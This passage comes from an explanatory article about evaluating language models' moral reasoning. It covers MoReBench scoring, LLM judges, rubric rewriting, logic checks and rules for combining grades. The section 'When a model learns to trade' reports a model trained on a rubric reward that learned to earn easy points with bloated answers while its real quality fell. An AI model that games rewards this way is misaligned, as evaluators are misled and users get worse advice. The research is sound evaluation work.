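Longer answers have more chances to meet a criterion. To offset this, Chiu and colleagues also report a corrected score, which is the score per 1,000 characters of the model's average text length. The visible reasoning of Qwen3-30B, a small open model, had the highest uncorrected score, 70.3, but averaged 3,691 characters, so its corrected score was 19.0. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest corrected score, 40.0, with an uncorrected score of 50.9 and an average of 1,272 characters.

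This correction penalizes long answers too heavily. It assumes that an answer twice as long should meet twice as many criteria, though the obvious points usually come first and later ones are harder to find. The problem is worse because answers also earn credit for avoiding errors, and these negative criteria hold about a tenth of the benchmark's total weight. A model that replied to every dilemma with the same harmless 100-character sentence would score about 10 before the correction and almost 100 after it, more than double the best real result. A fairer test would give every model the same word limit and leave the scores uncorrected.

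### How well a judge applies the criteria

To choose an LLM judge, Chiu and colleagues had three models answer 100 of the dilemmas. Two experts independently decided whether each answer met each criterion, and the researchers randomly picked one expert's verdict each time to form a standard of 7,176 verdicts. They calculated each judge's macro F1 for each model's answers and for each of the two types of dilemma, then ranked the judges by their lowest of these five scores.

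GPT-5 came first with 77.5. The open model gpt-oss-120b reached 76.3 for $1.91 instead of $156, so the researchers used it for all further scoring.

The reported kappa between the two experts is 0.75, which would be substantial agreement. But a human expert's macro F1 against the same standard is only 74.9, which is hard to reconcile with that kappa. When two graders pass about the same share of criteria, macro F1 equals (1 + κ) / 2, so a kappa of 0.75 should come with a macro F1 of about 87.5, and a macro F1 of 74.9 implies a kappa of about 0.5. Since 74.9 is so close to 0.75, the reported kappa may be the macro F1, mislabeled.

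Of the 20 judge set-ups, 17 had a higher overall macro F1 than the human expert. If the experts' kappa was near 0.5, the judges agreed with an expert about as closely as another expert would, but the experts often disagreed about whether an answer had met a criterion. Even perfect agreement would show only that a judge can apply the rubric. The researchers separately used essays to test whether the rubric identifies good moral reasoning.

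### Essays for opposite conclusions

For 30 of the dilemmas, six experts each wrote essays of about 500 words at three levels of quality. The low-quality essays imitated a middle-school pupil who decides quickly and ignores most of the people affected. The medium-quality essays imitated a college student, and the high-quality ones a trained philosopher. Each set of essays defended a randomly chosen conclusion. Five other experts then wrote high-quality essays defending the opposite conclusions.

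The three levels received significantly different scores. According to *Notes on MoReBench*, a reader's summary on the forum LessWrong, the rubrics separate bad reasoning from good but are less reliable at separating medium quality from high. That would make them more useful for identifying careless answers than for ranking the competent answers that most current models write.

The two sets of high-quality essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55, with no significant difference (p = 0.56). Chiu and colleagues conclude that the rubrics don't favour one line of reasoning over another, but the test's design can't show that. Suppose every rubric gave one of its two conclusions an unfair 10 points. Because the first group's conclusions were random, each group would have argued for the favoured side about half the time. Each group's average would have risen by about 5 points, so the averages would still have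 matched.

Comparing the two essays within each dilemma would reveal such a bias. If essays defending one conclusion regularly outscored those defending the other by more than the usual difference between two writers' scores, the rubric would be favouring that conclusion. The Himalayan rubric suggests that open criteria are possible, but the published averages don't show how many of the other 999 rubrics are equally fair.

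### Which text to grade

Most of the published scores come from the models' thinking traces, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest trace score of 14 models, 36.1, but came fifth on final answers with 74.3. For models such as GPT-5, the company releases only a generated summary of the trace, and the Gemini traces that Chiu and colleagues print also read like summaries. A low trace score may therefore mean only that the summary left out details. When someone wants advice, the final answer is the natural thing to grade.

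Reasoning traces are still worth reading because they can affect the decision. In another experiment, the researchers replaced three models' own reasoning with an expert's essay. The models changed their original choice in 81–92% of cases when the essay opposed it, compared with 1–10% when the essay supported it.

Handoko and colleagues conclude from the trace scores that models avoid harm but may be illogical. On average, the traces satisfied 81% of the harmlessness criteria and only 48% of the logical process criteria. Part of this gap probably comes from how the criteria work. Both harmlessness criteria in the Himalayan rubric are negative, so an empty trace would satisfy them.

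The "logical process" label also covers more than logic. In the Himalayan rubric, each of the seven criteria with that label checks for a particular consideration or consequence, such as the loss of grant funding if the team turns back. The criterion on how the reasoning supports the decision is under "helpful outcome". At least in this rubric, an answer would score low on logic for leaving out consequences, even if it didn't contradict itself.

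### Grading by a stated moral theory

Another way to handle disagreement is to choose a moral theory in advance and grade how well the answer applies it. Chiu and colleagues wrote separate rubrics for 150 dilemmas, each based on one of five theories. Under Bentham's act utilitarianism, the right action produces the best balance of good over bad for everyone affected. Under Scanlon's contractualism, the right action follows principles nobody could reasonably reject, which are identified by comparing individuals' strongest complaints instead of adding up benefits.

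In the BRCA1 case, a utilitarian answer would have to count the future patients who might avoid testing if they heard that doctors disclose results. A contractualist answer would compare the sister's complaint that she could die if the doctor stays silent with the patient's complaint that her doctor broke a promise.

The models' final answers earned 77% of the rubric weight for Kant's ethics of duty and 76% for utilitarianism. They did worst, at 69%, on Gauthier's contractarianism, which derives morality from a bargain between self-interested people. Grading against one theory narrows the target and should leave less to dispute, which would suit a philosophy exam. It helps the doctor less, because she didn't ask for a utilitarian answer and may not accept the theory.

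### When models write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar argue that low scores on the benchmark reflect the test more than the models. Lazar had also worked on *Discerning What Matters*, which was more sceptical. Zhu and Lazar gave models the human experts' instructions and asked for a rubric for each dilemma. Then gpt-oss-120b, again the judge, checked whether each human criterion made the same point as one in the model's rubric.

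On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models captured 84–89% of the human criteria by weight. When the same models answered the dilemmas in the ordinary way, they scored 68–72. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models know most of the relevant considerations but don't put all of them into one answer. Omitting some is reasonable, since a good adviser also leaves things out.

But small, old models did almost as well. Mistral 7B, released in 2023, captured 86% of the human criteria, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its ordinary answers scored only 54. Either a weak model can identify nearly everything that matters in these dilemmas, or the check is easy to pass. Running the check on a list written for a different dilemma would help show which. If the judge still found many matches, the high figures would reflect generic phrases such as "considers everyone affected".

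A second comparison by Zhu and Lazar gives a much lower figure. They used an embedding model, which turns texts into numbers so that software can measure how similar the texts are. At the similarity cut-off they chose, only 53.5% of the points in the human rubrics had a close match in the models' rubrics. They warn that the cut-off is imperfect and can miss a match when the same concern is phrased differently. The true overlap could lie anywhere between the two figures.

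A list is also easier to produce than an argument. A model can write "weighs the patient's confidentiality against the harm to her sister" without weighing anything, and the judge will match it to the same line in the human rubric. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that writing a rubric shows knowledge, while an answer shows the ability to organise that knowledge.

Across 11 models and 100 dilemmas, they also counted 5,748 points found only in the models' rubrics and 2,542 found only in the human ones. The difference is partly because the models' lists were longer, and many of the models' extra points were general advice about reasoning, such as connecting the reasons to the conclusion. On consequences, harms and benefits, slightly more points were found only in the human rubrics (917) than only in the models' (878).

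In one dilemma, a music journalist must decide whether to write an anniversary feature about a band whose singer faces credible allegations of misconduct. The model's rubric lacked two points that were in the human one, that the other band members might be blameless and that another journalist might write the feature anyway. It included two others instead, that the journalist could consult an editor and that a lifelong fan might be biased. All four points are useful, but the human ones depend more on the details of the case.

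### Rewriting the criteria

The experts were told that each criterion should describe what most good answers would contain, not a point specific to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check all 11,450 public criteria against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. This process changed 5,043 criteria, or 44%. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 17 and 21 points.

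Some of the complaints are clearly fair. In a dilemma about refusing medication, one criterion required the answer to explain that refusal leaves the therapist with an unclear path forward. A thoughtful answer could easily omit this. The Himalayan rubric has similar criteria. For example, it gives 2 points for saying that Alex is the strongest climber and 2 for conceding that going on may show more respect for a colleague's wishes.

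Wording also made some human criteria harder to meet. One human criterion was that the answer "honestly assesses" whether a small dormitory room is suitable and humane for a large dog, while a model's criterion was that it "considers" the dog's welfare and living conditions. The judge failed one answer on the human version but passed it on the model version. Across 5,181 pairs of matching or closely related criteria, answers met the human version 81.4% of the time and the model version 89.4%.

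The 44% figure is less reliable, because GPT-5.4 was the strictest of three models that Zhu and Lazar tried as checkers. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, 23.8% of the human criteria and 5.8% of the model-written ones broke the rule according to all three. So the human criteria were more specific whichever model checked them, but the share that needed rewriting depends on the checker. These figures include no human philosopher's judgments, and language models may rate criteria that sound like their own more favorably.

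The rewritten criteria are also very easy to satisfy. The one about the therapist now requires an answer to address the practical implications of declining medication, which almost any relevant answer will do. For five models that Zhu and Lazar examined more closely, scores on the changed criteria rose from 52–59% to 94–97%. Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, scored 89.0 overall after the rewrite, compared with 91.8 for the best model and 90.2 for Claude Opus 4.6.

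The original criteria didn't separate the models well either. Gemma had scored 69.7 on them, slightly below GPT-5.4 and above Claude Sonnet 4. But the rewrite narrowed the range across all 13 models further, from 11.7 points to 7.6. A test that nearly every model passes can show that they meet a basic standard, but it is little help in identifying which of them reasons best.

Scoring the essays from the earlier test on the rewritten criteria could show whether the changes made the benchmark fairer or only easier. If the philosopher-style essays scored about 90 and the pupil-style ones 40, the new criteria would be an improvement. If both scored about 90, the new criteria would no longer measure what the original ones did.

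### Compared with philosophers

Zhu and Lazar say that without a human comparison, nobody can tell whether meeting 60% of a rubric is better or worse than a person would do. The expert essays allow a rough comparison. Philosophers trying to write excellent answers scored 53–55%, while the final answers of the 14 models in *MoReBench* averaged 72%. The comparison favours the models because their answers were longer than the 500 words the philosophers had, and it covers only 30 dilemmas. Even so, if experts score 55%, a model's score of 70% is weak evidence that it reasons badly.

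In a separate study, *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested 12 leading models on applying a moral principle to a situation step by step. Their follow-up experiments also suggest that the output format and the framing of the task accounted for a large share of the low scores.

There is therefore less reason for pessimism about models than the first *MoReBench* results suggested. Zhu and Lazar have shown that many criteria were too narrow and that models can name most of the considerations a philosopher would raise. They haven't shown that models weigh these considerations well, because neither a list nor a set of very broad criteria tests that. They also accept that such rubrics can't yet show whether a recommendation follows from the reasons given for it.

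## How is the logic of a long answer checked?

An argument can break in several ways, and a method that finds one kind of fault can miss another.

### Three kinds of fault

Two statements contradict each other if they can't both be true. The BRCA1 answer contains no contradictions. It would contain one if its last sentence read "Write to the sister this week, because she is in serious danger", since the sentence before it calls the danger low.

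The answer's actual fault is a conclusion that doesn't follow, since the advice to write to the sister breaks the answer's own rule.

The answer also relies on an unstated premise. Its only support for the claim that the danger is low is the sister's 5% chance of carrying the variant, which the reader has to assume is a small danger. That is defensible for BRCA1, because her lifetime risk of breast cancer would be barely above average. But the same reasoning would fail for a variant that killed every carrier within a year, because a 5% chance of carrying it would be a grave danger.

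Every argument leaves some premises unstated, so a missing premise is a fault only if it is false or open to dispute. A grader can spot a missing premise from the text alone but needs medical knowledge, and sometimes a moral view, to decide whether it is a fault.

### Comparing statements in pairs

The standard way to search for contradictions by computer is natural language inference, in which a model classifies whether one statement implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. To check a whole answer, the grader splits it into claims, as in a fact check, and compares each claim with every other. An answer with n claims has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 12 claims make 66 pairs and 50 claims make 1,225.

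This would catch "the danger is low" next to "she is in serious danger". It would miss the fault that the BRCA1 answer really has, which takes three statements:

1. Override the refusal only if the danger is high.
2. The danger is low.
3. Override the refusal.

Any two of these claims can be true together, but all three can't. The first and second imply that the doctor should respect the refusal. The first and third are consistent if the danger is high, and the second and third are consistent if the rule doesn't exist. Checking every group of three claims would catch the contradiction, but an answer with 50 claims has 19,600 such groups. An LLM judge that reads the whole answer at once doesn't have to check each group separately, but it has to find the contradiction without being told which claims to compare.

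Rubric grading is closely related to checking for contradictions. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI-written professional reports, describes its judge's task as inference with two possible results. The report either meets a criterion or doesn't, so one that never mentions the point fails. That suits a rubric, but a search for contradictions needs a third result, "unrelated", because most pairs of statements in an answer have nothing to do with each other.

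### Finding the step that fails

A mark for logic is more useful if the grader can point to where the argument went wrong. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, had an LLM judge do this for maths solutions. For each criterion, the judge decides whether the solution meets it and gives the number of the step most closely tied to that verdict. In training, a model can then earn credit for its good steps without also earning it for bad steps in the same solution.

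Solutions often mix right and wrong steps. The researchers sampled about 1,000 solutions by a small model, Qwen3-8B, and had an LLM check every step. In solutions that reached a wrong answer, 49.9% of the steps were right. In solutions that reached the right answer, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and half of those solutions (194 of 388) contained at least one wrong step, so a correct conclusion is weak evidence that the argument for it is sound.

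When checking a step, the LLM assumes that all the earlier steps are correct. This keeps a factual error from counting again as a logical one. In the BRCA1 answer, the main steps would come out like this:

| Step | Claim | Does it hold if the earlier steps are true? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The sister has a 5% chance of carrying the variant | Nothing comes before it, so this is a question for the fact check |
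| 2 | Override the refusal only if the danger is high and persuasion has failed | Yes, as a reasonable rule |
| 3 | The danger is low | Yes, if 5% counts as a small danger |
| 4 | The doctor has not tried persuasion | Nothing earlier supports or contradicts it |
| 5 | Write to the sister this week | No, this breaks the rule in step 2 |

Two of the researchers marked 664 criteria across 100 solutions to test the judge that applied the rubrics. Their verdicts on whether a solution met a criterion matched the judge's in 89.3% of cases (kappa = 0.76). When the researchers and the judge both pointed to a specific step, it was the same step 80.7% of the time.

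Graders would probably agree less often on which step is wrong in an ethical argument. The maths solutions came in numbered steps, while the BRCA1 answer is a paragraph that two graders might divide differently. The doctor's adviser could also repair the answer by either dropping the rule in step 2 or changing the advice in step 5, so one careful grader might fault the rule and another the advice. Finally, the LLM that checked single steps was given the correct final answer, but a question with several defensible conclusions has no single correct answer to give.

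### Logic criteria written by experts

Specialists can also write the logical requirements into the rubric. For *ProfBench*, 38 people with training in physics, chemistry, finance or consulting wrote 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague, each with roughly 15 to 60 criteria. Of these criteria, 62.9% concern reasoning, and most of those concern logical validity and correctness. Another 34.1% concern whether the report extracts the right information, and 3% concern style.

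The reasoning label covers some criteria that only check whether an answer includes a particular statement. One task is to write an investment memo on bonds that pay for vaccination campaigns. A reasoning criterion for it requires the memo to state that vaccines are among the most successful and cost-effective health investments. A memo could include that statement and still draw conclusions that don't follow. MoReBench's "logical process" criteria have the same weakness. A criterion such as "recommends an action that follows from the reasons given" tests the argument itself, but it is much harder to grade than whether a sentence is present.

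Specialists agreed almost perfectly on whether a report met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.912 on 1,127 verdicts. Narrow criteria probably explain much of this agreement. LLM judges did much worse. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached a macro F1 of 79.2, while the specialists' kappa corresponds to a macro F1 of about 96 if graders pass about the same share of criteria.

Every judge that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on reasoning than on extraction. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 77.4 on reasoning and 81.3 on extraction, and GPT-5 scored 76.7 and 78.3. Giving GPT-5 more time to think raised its reasoning score only slightly, from 75.2 at the lowest setting to 76.7 at the highest. All the judges were models from 2025 or earlier.

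### A judge that missed broken arguments

Broad criteria leave more to the LLM judge, and in one legal exam the judge handled them badly. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment on a set case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on this task: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model. The official examining committee marked the three judgments, and then GPT-4o marked them using criteria taken from the committee's documents and a list of 12 correct findings.

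| Criterion | Marked by | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal provisions (out of 30) | Committee | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | GPT-4o | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| Factual analysis (out of 30) | Committee | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| | GPT-4o | 27 | 27 | 25 |
| Total (out of 100) | Committee | 37 | 30 | 8 |
| | GPT-4o | 88 | 90 | 85 |

The committee's marks put all three judgments below the pass mark of 50, while GPT-4o's put them all well above it. GPT-4o's marks also varied much less, with 5 points between the best and worst judgments, compared with 29 in the committee's.

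The factual analysis row matters most for logic, because GPT-4o's instructions define it to include whether the decision is a justified consequence of the findings. The published results also have a "logic flow" column, but the committee's marks and GPT-4o's marks there don't measure the same thing. The committee gave 7, 5 and 0 points, while GPT-4o gave 10, 9 and 9, and GPT-4o's full output shows that its marks were for the wording of the ruling.

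The written comments show what GPT-4o overlooked as a judge. The committee found that parts of Claude's judgment contradicted one another, and that it gave flawed reasons for a largely correct ruling. GPT-4o's only complaint about the analysis was that it could link facts to legal conclusions in more detail. The committee considered Bielik's text too terse to understand, while GPT-4o called parts of it verbose.

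In at least one case, the judge model detected an error but underestimated its importance. According to the committee, Bielik misidentified the central legal issue by misapplying a paragraph of Article 107 of the procurement law. GPT-4o, which had been prompted to grade with the critical eye of a senior judge, noted that Bielik had relied on the wrong paragraph. It called this a "minor discrepancy" and deducted 2 points out of 30.

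The study covers only three texts on a single case. Exam rules did not allow a blind test, so the committee knew that AI had written the texts, though its members said the flaws were too obvious for this to matter. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its marks are poor evidence of how a current model would grade. Other researchers have compared human and LLM marks on German legal exams.

### Asking again

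The grader can also ask the same question again, or change a detail that shouldn't matter, and check whether the advice and the reasons stay the same. For example, if the doctor mentioned that her train was late that morning, the advice about the sister shouldn't change.

*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 60 medical dilemmas, presenting each dilemma three times and asking for a yes or no with a reason. DeepSeek-R1 gave the same answer all three times in 85% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90%, GPT-5 in 95%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3-8B in 100%. The researchers used a setting that reduces random variation, so ordinary users would probably see answers change more often.

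Perfect stability did not show good judgement, because a model that answered "no" to everything would also be perfectly stable. Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, was perfectly stable but endorsed the proposed action in only 17% of its runs, compared with 39–44% for the other four models. It was the model that disagreed in 13 of the 19 cases where only one did.

The study mainly measures whether models give the same answer, rather than whether they use the same reasoning. Across all pairs of models, the answers matched 79% of the time (kappa 0.55). But in two of seven sampled cases where all five models answered "no", their main justifications differed materially.

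### Details that should not matter

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, changed the question instead of repeating it. They collected 60 short texts and images with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood, such as a story about a picnic or a foul smell, and placed them before moral questions. They left out extreme events such as a death in the family, which could excuse someone from their usual duties. Deciding that a detail is irrelevant is itself a moral judgement, so the quality of the test depends on how well the details were chosen.

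The texts changed how likely the models were to give each verdict. In dilemmas where both options broke a moral rule, the probability of choosing a given option moved by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The largest average shift, 48 points, came from a small model, Gemma 3 4B, judging everyday behaviour. Unpleasant texts made it much more likely to call the behaviour wrong. A shift in probability doesn't always change the verdict, since a model that goes from 90% to 70% still gives the same answer most of the time.

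For longer stories from an online forum, the models also had to explain their verdicts. The verdict probabilities moved by up to 28 points on average, but the moral values mentioned in the explanations, such as fairness or loyalty, didn't change significantly. The stated reasons therefore may not have decided the verdict. This evidence is limited because the software that classified the explanations recognised only five broad values and could have missed changes in how the models weighed them.

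Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and made the effect larger in two of them. Three of the four main models were small, and the effects were consistently weaker in the fourth, GPT-4.1. Shaw and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results apply to larger models.

### Stable but inconsistent

A model can pass these tests with a bad argument. If it gave the flawed BRCA1 answer word for word ten times, with or without the late train, its advice would be stable but would break the answer's own rule every time. A model can also fail the tests with good arguments. One run might recommend telling the sister and the next might recommend respecting the refusal, each with reasons that support its conclusion. A grader who marks each answer on its own should give both full marks for logic, although a doctor would have good reason to distrust a model whose advice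 changes from one run to the next.

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Xie and colleagues ran their judge ten times on each of ten solutions. Its verdicts on the criteria matched across runs 98.3% of the time, and its choice of step matched 99.7% of the time. But in the comparison with humans, it chose a different step from the humans in almost one case in five.

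## How are the three checks combined into one grade?

A grader who has marked facts, ethics and logic separately often still needs a single grade to decide whether an answer passes or which of two models did better. The same marks can produce very different grades depending on the rule that combines them.

### Three rules, one set of marks

The consistent version of the BRCA1 answer puts the sister's risk at 5% and then, following its own rule, advises the doctor to respect the refusal. It fails only the criterion on the sister's risk, worth 2 of the 13 points, so a weighted sum gives it 11/13, or 85%. If the weakest check sets the grade, it scores 60%, because it earns 3 of the 5 points for facts and full marks on the other two checks. If the risk figure is a gate, meaning a criterion whose failure caps or cancels the whole grade, the answer fails.

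The table compares it with two other answers that each miss one 2-point criterion, and with the original flawed answer.

| What the answer gets wrong | Facts | Ethics | Logic | Weighted sum | Weakest check | Gate on the risk figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister's risk | 60% | 100% | 100% | 85% | 60% | Fail |
| No gentler first step | 100% | 60% | 100% | 85% | 60% | 85% |
| Advice breaks its own rule | 100% | 100% | 33% | 85% | 33% | 85% |
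| Sister's risk, and advice breaks its own rule | 60% | 100% | 33% | 69% | 33% | Fail |

The weighted sum gives the first three answers the same grade, although the first misleads the doctor about the sister's danger and the second only leaves out a useful suggestion. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) calls this kind of rule compensatory, a term from decision theory, because strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A rule is non-compensatory if one poor result limits the total.

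The weakest-check rule is only partly non-compensatory. Good ethics can't make up for bad facts, but getting the law right still partly offsets the wrong risk figure, since both count as facts. The grade also depends on how many criteria each check has. Contradictory advice lowers the grade so much in the table because logic has only 3 points. Adding another logic criterion, worth 3 points and easy to meet, would raise that answer's logic mark from 33% to 67%.

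A weighted sum is reasonable when the faults are minor and mostly independent, or when the aim is to rank models on their average over many answers. Using the lowest of the three scores as the grade suits something like a licensing exam, where a candidate has to be competent in every area. A gate makes sense when one failure makes the rest of the answer useless or dangerous, and graders can reliably tell whether it has occurred. A gate on the sister's risk meets both conditions. "Recommends telling the sister" would be a bad gate, because thoughtful specialists disagree about it.

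Designers can also adjust the sum while still letting a high score on one check offset a low score on another. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a 129-criterion test of AI-built financial spreadsheets, fixes each category's share of the grade in advance, so a category doesn't count for more just because it has more criteria. If each of the three BRCA1 checks counted for a third of the grade, the answer with the wrong risk would score 87% and the one with contradictory advice 78%.

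*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark of reasoning problems, multiplies each criterion's score by the judge's confidence before averaging. A pass with a confidence of 0.6 then earns 0.6 points, while a fail earns nothing however unsure the judge is. This would work poorly for ethics criteria, because a careful judge should often be unsure about them, and the answer would lose marks for the judge's uncertainty.

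### What an average can hide

In *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026) graded two AI models' advice on 12 authorship cases from 2020 that journal editors had brought to the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), an advisory body. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 each advised on every case under three prompts, one minimal and two more detailed. The researchers then marked the advice from 1 to 5 on each of seven equally weighted domains.

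| Domain | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the COPE forum's advice | 3.97 | 3.88 |
| Identifies the ethical issues | 3.91 | 3.82 |
| Gives advice an editor can act on | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Consistent with COPE principles | 4.12 | 4.45 |
| Safe and free of invented content | 4.88 | 4.88 |
| Clear and well structured | 5.00 | 4.97 |
| Appropriate overall | 4.03 | 3.82 |
| Average of the seven | 4.42 | 4.40 |

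None of the differences between the models was statistically significant. Both models scored lowest, or tied for lowest, on identifying the ethical issues, which is arguably the most important part of the task. Near-perfect marks for clarity and practicality raise their averages, which fall to 4.18 and 4.17 without those two domains.

Every answer got 5 for being practical, including some bad ones. For example, under the minimal prompt, Gemini suggested that a journal might in rare cases publish a paper whose authors nobody could reach, which the researchers call potentially unethical and risky. That answer would have failed if risky advice meant an automatic fail. The seven domains also overlap, since "appropriate overall" repeats much of what the other six measure.

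The two graders' kappa was 0.76, which is substantial agreement. But they had designed the rubric themselves, practised on three pilot cases together and graded without blinding. Their agreement shows that they read the rubric the same way, but an outside ethicist might read it differently. Twelve cases are also only enough to detect large differences between models.

### When a model learns to trade

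Trading one fault for another does more damage when a model trains on the grade. In reinforcement learning, a model receives a grade for each answer as a reward and gradually shifts towards whatever earns a higher one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical questions with a weighted sum as the reward. The model's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate physician-written criteria, which measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the user.

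The trained model had learned to earn easy points. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires that the answer not bury the referral in text. The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to see how different changes affected the reward. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

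They then sorted the same criteria, without rewording them, into groups that earn points only if the answer meets every criterion in the group. This recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. If each check in the BRCA1 example were such a group, the answer that gives the wrong risk would lose all 5 points for facts and score 8/13, or 62%.

The full method, ProRubric, also gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points if it applies. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Having the judge give one holistic mark for the whole list recovered nearly 40% of the loss, slightly more than the plain groups did. A language model applied all the criteria, including the physicians', so it is unknown how far clinicians would agree with these scores.

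*From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how they were combined, and found no consistent gain. This seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the paper varied the weights and hierarchy of the criteria, not whether one failure can cancel points earned elsewhere. The two results are compatible if fine-tuning the weights matters less than limiting when strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another.

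### Gates in use

Several recent benchmarks use gates. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on long professional projects, gives its fatal criteria a weight of zero and checks them separately from the sum. In one task in *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the agent writes instructions for a cutting machine. If the tool would collide with something or gouge the part, the score is 0, however close the finished shape is to the target.

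*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a softer gate, which cancels the grade if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Under this rule, a BRCA1 answer that called the sister's risk "substantial" without giving a number might keep its grade, but not if it was also vague about the law.

Gates increase the effect of a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails a good answer on the risk criterion, the answer loses 2 of 13 points under a weighted sum but all 13 under a gate. Each added gate also makes a wrongful failure more likely. With three independent gates, a judge that wrongly fails 5% of correct items would fail about 14% of faultless answers. Since judges with reference answers tend to be too strict, a gate needs a more reliable check than an ordinary criterion does.

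Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRubrics*, let the judge choose which criterion to use as the gate. Their rubrics separate hard rules, which the request states, from principles, which describe good answers in general. In a prompt for producing training examples, they ask the judge to compare two answers and first pick one "Gatekeeper Criterion" from the rubric. It must be something a judge can verify without opinion, such as a word limit or a required format, and not a requirement such as "be creative".

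In one example, a user asked for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. The judge model trained on OpenRubrics checked the limit first and chose the answer that kept to it. Two other judge models preferred a longer answer that broke the limit.

This kind of gate wouldn't catch the error in the BRCA1 answer. The instructions for writing the rubrics ban references to specific facts, so "about 50%" could not be a criterion. The judge would have to choose a more general criterion, and might choose a different one for another pair of answers. The prompt also doesn't require an answer that fails the gatekeeper to lose, so the judge decides how much the failure counts.

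### Cancelling what rests on a false claim

An ordinary gate cancels the whole answer. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JADE*, cancel only the parts that depend on a false claim. Their system builds a checklist from expert-written principles and adds questions about the particular answer. Some questions are about evidence, which a model checks by searching the web, and others are about reasoning. Each reasoning item can be linked to the factual claims it depends on, and scores zero if any of those claims fails the check. The final score is

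S = max(R, 0) × E

Here R is the weighted reasoning score after any cancellations, and E is the average reliability of the factual claims. Multiplying them means that good reasoning can't fully make up for bad evidence, or the reverse.

One report converted a price range of 999–1,199 Canadian dollars into about 730–875 US dollars. JADE found the conversion materially wrong and gave no credit to the pricing argument that relied on it.

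The result depends heavily on the links. Suppose JADE graded the consistent BRCA1 answer, using the rubric's ethics and logic criteria as the reasoning items. Five of its six checkable claims are true, so E is 0.83. The final score then depends on what counts as resting on the false 5%:

| Criteria linked to the false risk figure | R | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8/8 | 83% |
| Weighs confidentiality against harm | 5/8 | 52% |
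| Weighs confidentiality against harm, and advice follows from the reasons | 3/8 | 31% |

The middle row is the easiest to defend because the weighing of harms relies on the false figure, but the advice still follows from the reasons given. Linking both criteria would count a factual error as a logical one too.

Lin and colleagues tested JADE on 180 business reports that five experts had also graded. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.858, compared with 0.667 for a judge that gave one mark in a single call. A plain checklist written by a model raised the correlation to 0.769, and basing the checklist on expert-written principles raised it to 0.844. The rest of the system, including the fact-checking and the cancelling rule, added only 0.014, and the comparison doesn't test the cancelling rule on its own.

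JADE did much worse in medicine. On 474 HealthBench questions, scores from its own checklists had a rank correlation of only 0.228 with scores from the physicians' checklists. The correlation rose to 0.530 after the researchers removed a fifth of the questions, targeting those with highly specific clinical details such as exact doses. General principles can't supply such details, so an expert would still have to write down the important facts in a case like BRCA1.

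### When one mark leaks into another

All these rules work best if each mark measures only its own check. But a judge impressed by an answer's sensitive discussion of confidentiality may also mark its logic generously. This is inter-dimension dependence, where an answer's quality on one check affects its mark on another. In human grading it is called the halo effect. It weakens the weakest-check rule in particular, because a strong check raises the low mark that should have set the grade. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that LLM judges tend to give similar scores across dimensions even when an answer is clearly weaker on some of them.

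Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, measure the leak with a statistic called CorrGap. The idea is that a leak does most harm when a text is much better or worse on one dimension than on the others. The calculation starts with texts that people have marked on every dimension:

1. Choose a target dimension, such as factual accuracy, and convert all the human marks to percentiles so that the dimensions are comparable.
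2. For each text, take the difference between its percentile on the target and its average percentile on the other dimensions.
3. Among texts with the same human mark on the target, put the half with the largest differences in one group and the rest in another.
4. In each group, calculate the correlation between the judge's marks on the target and the human marks.
5. Take the difference between the two correlations, ignoring its sign.

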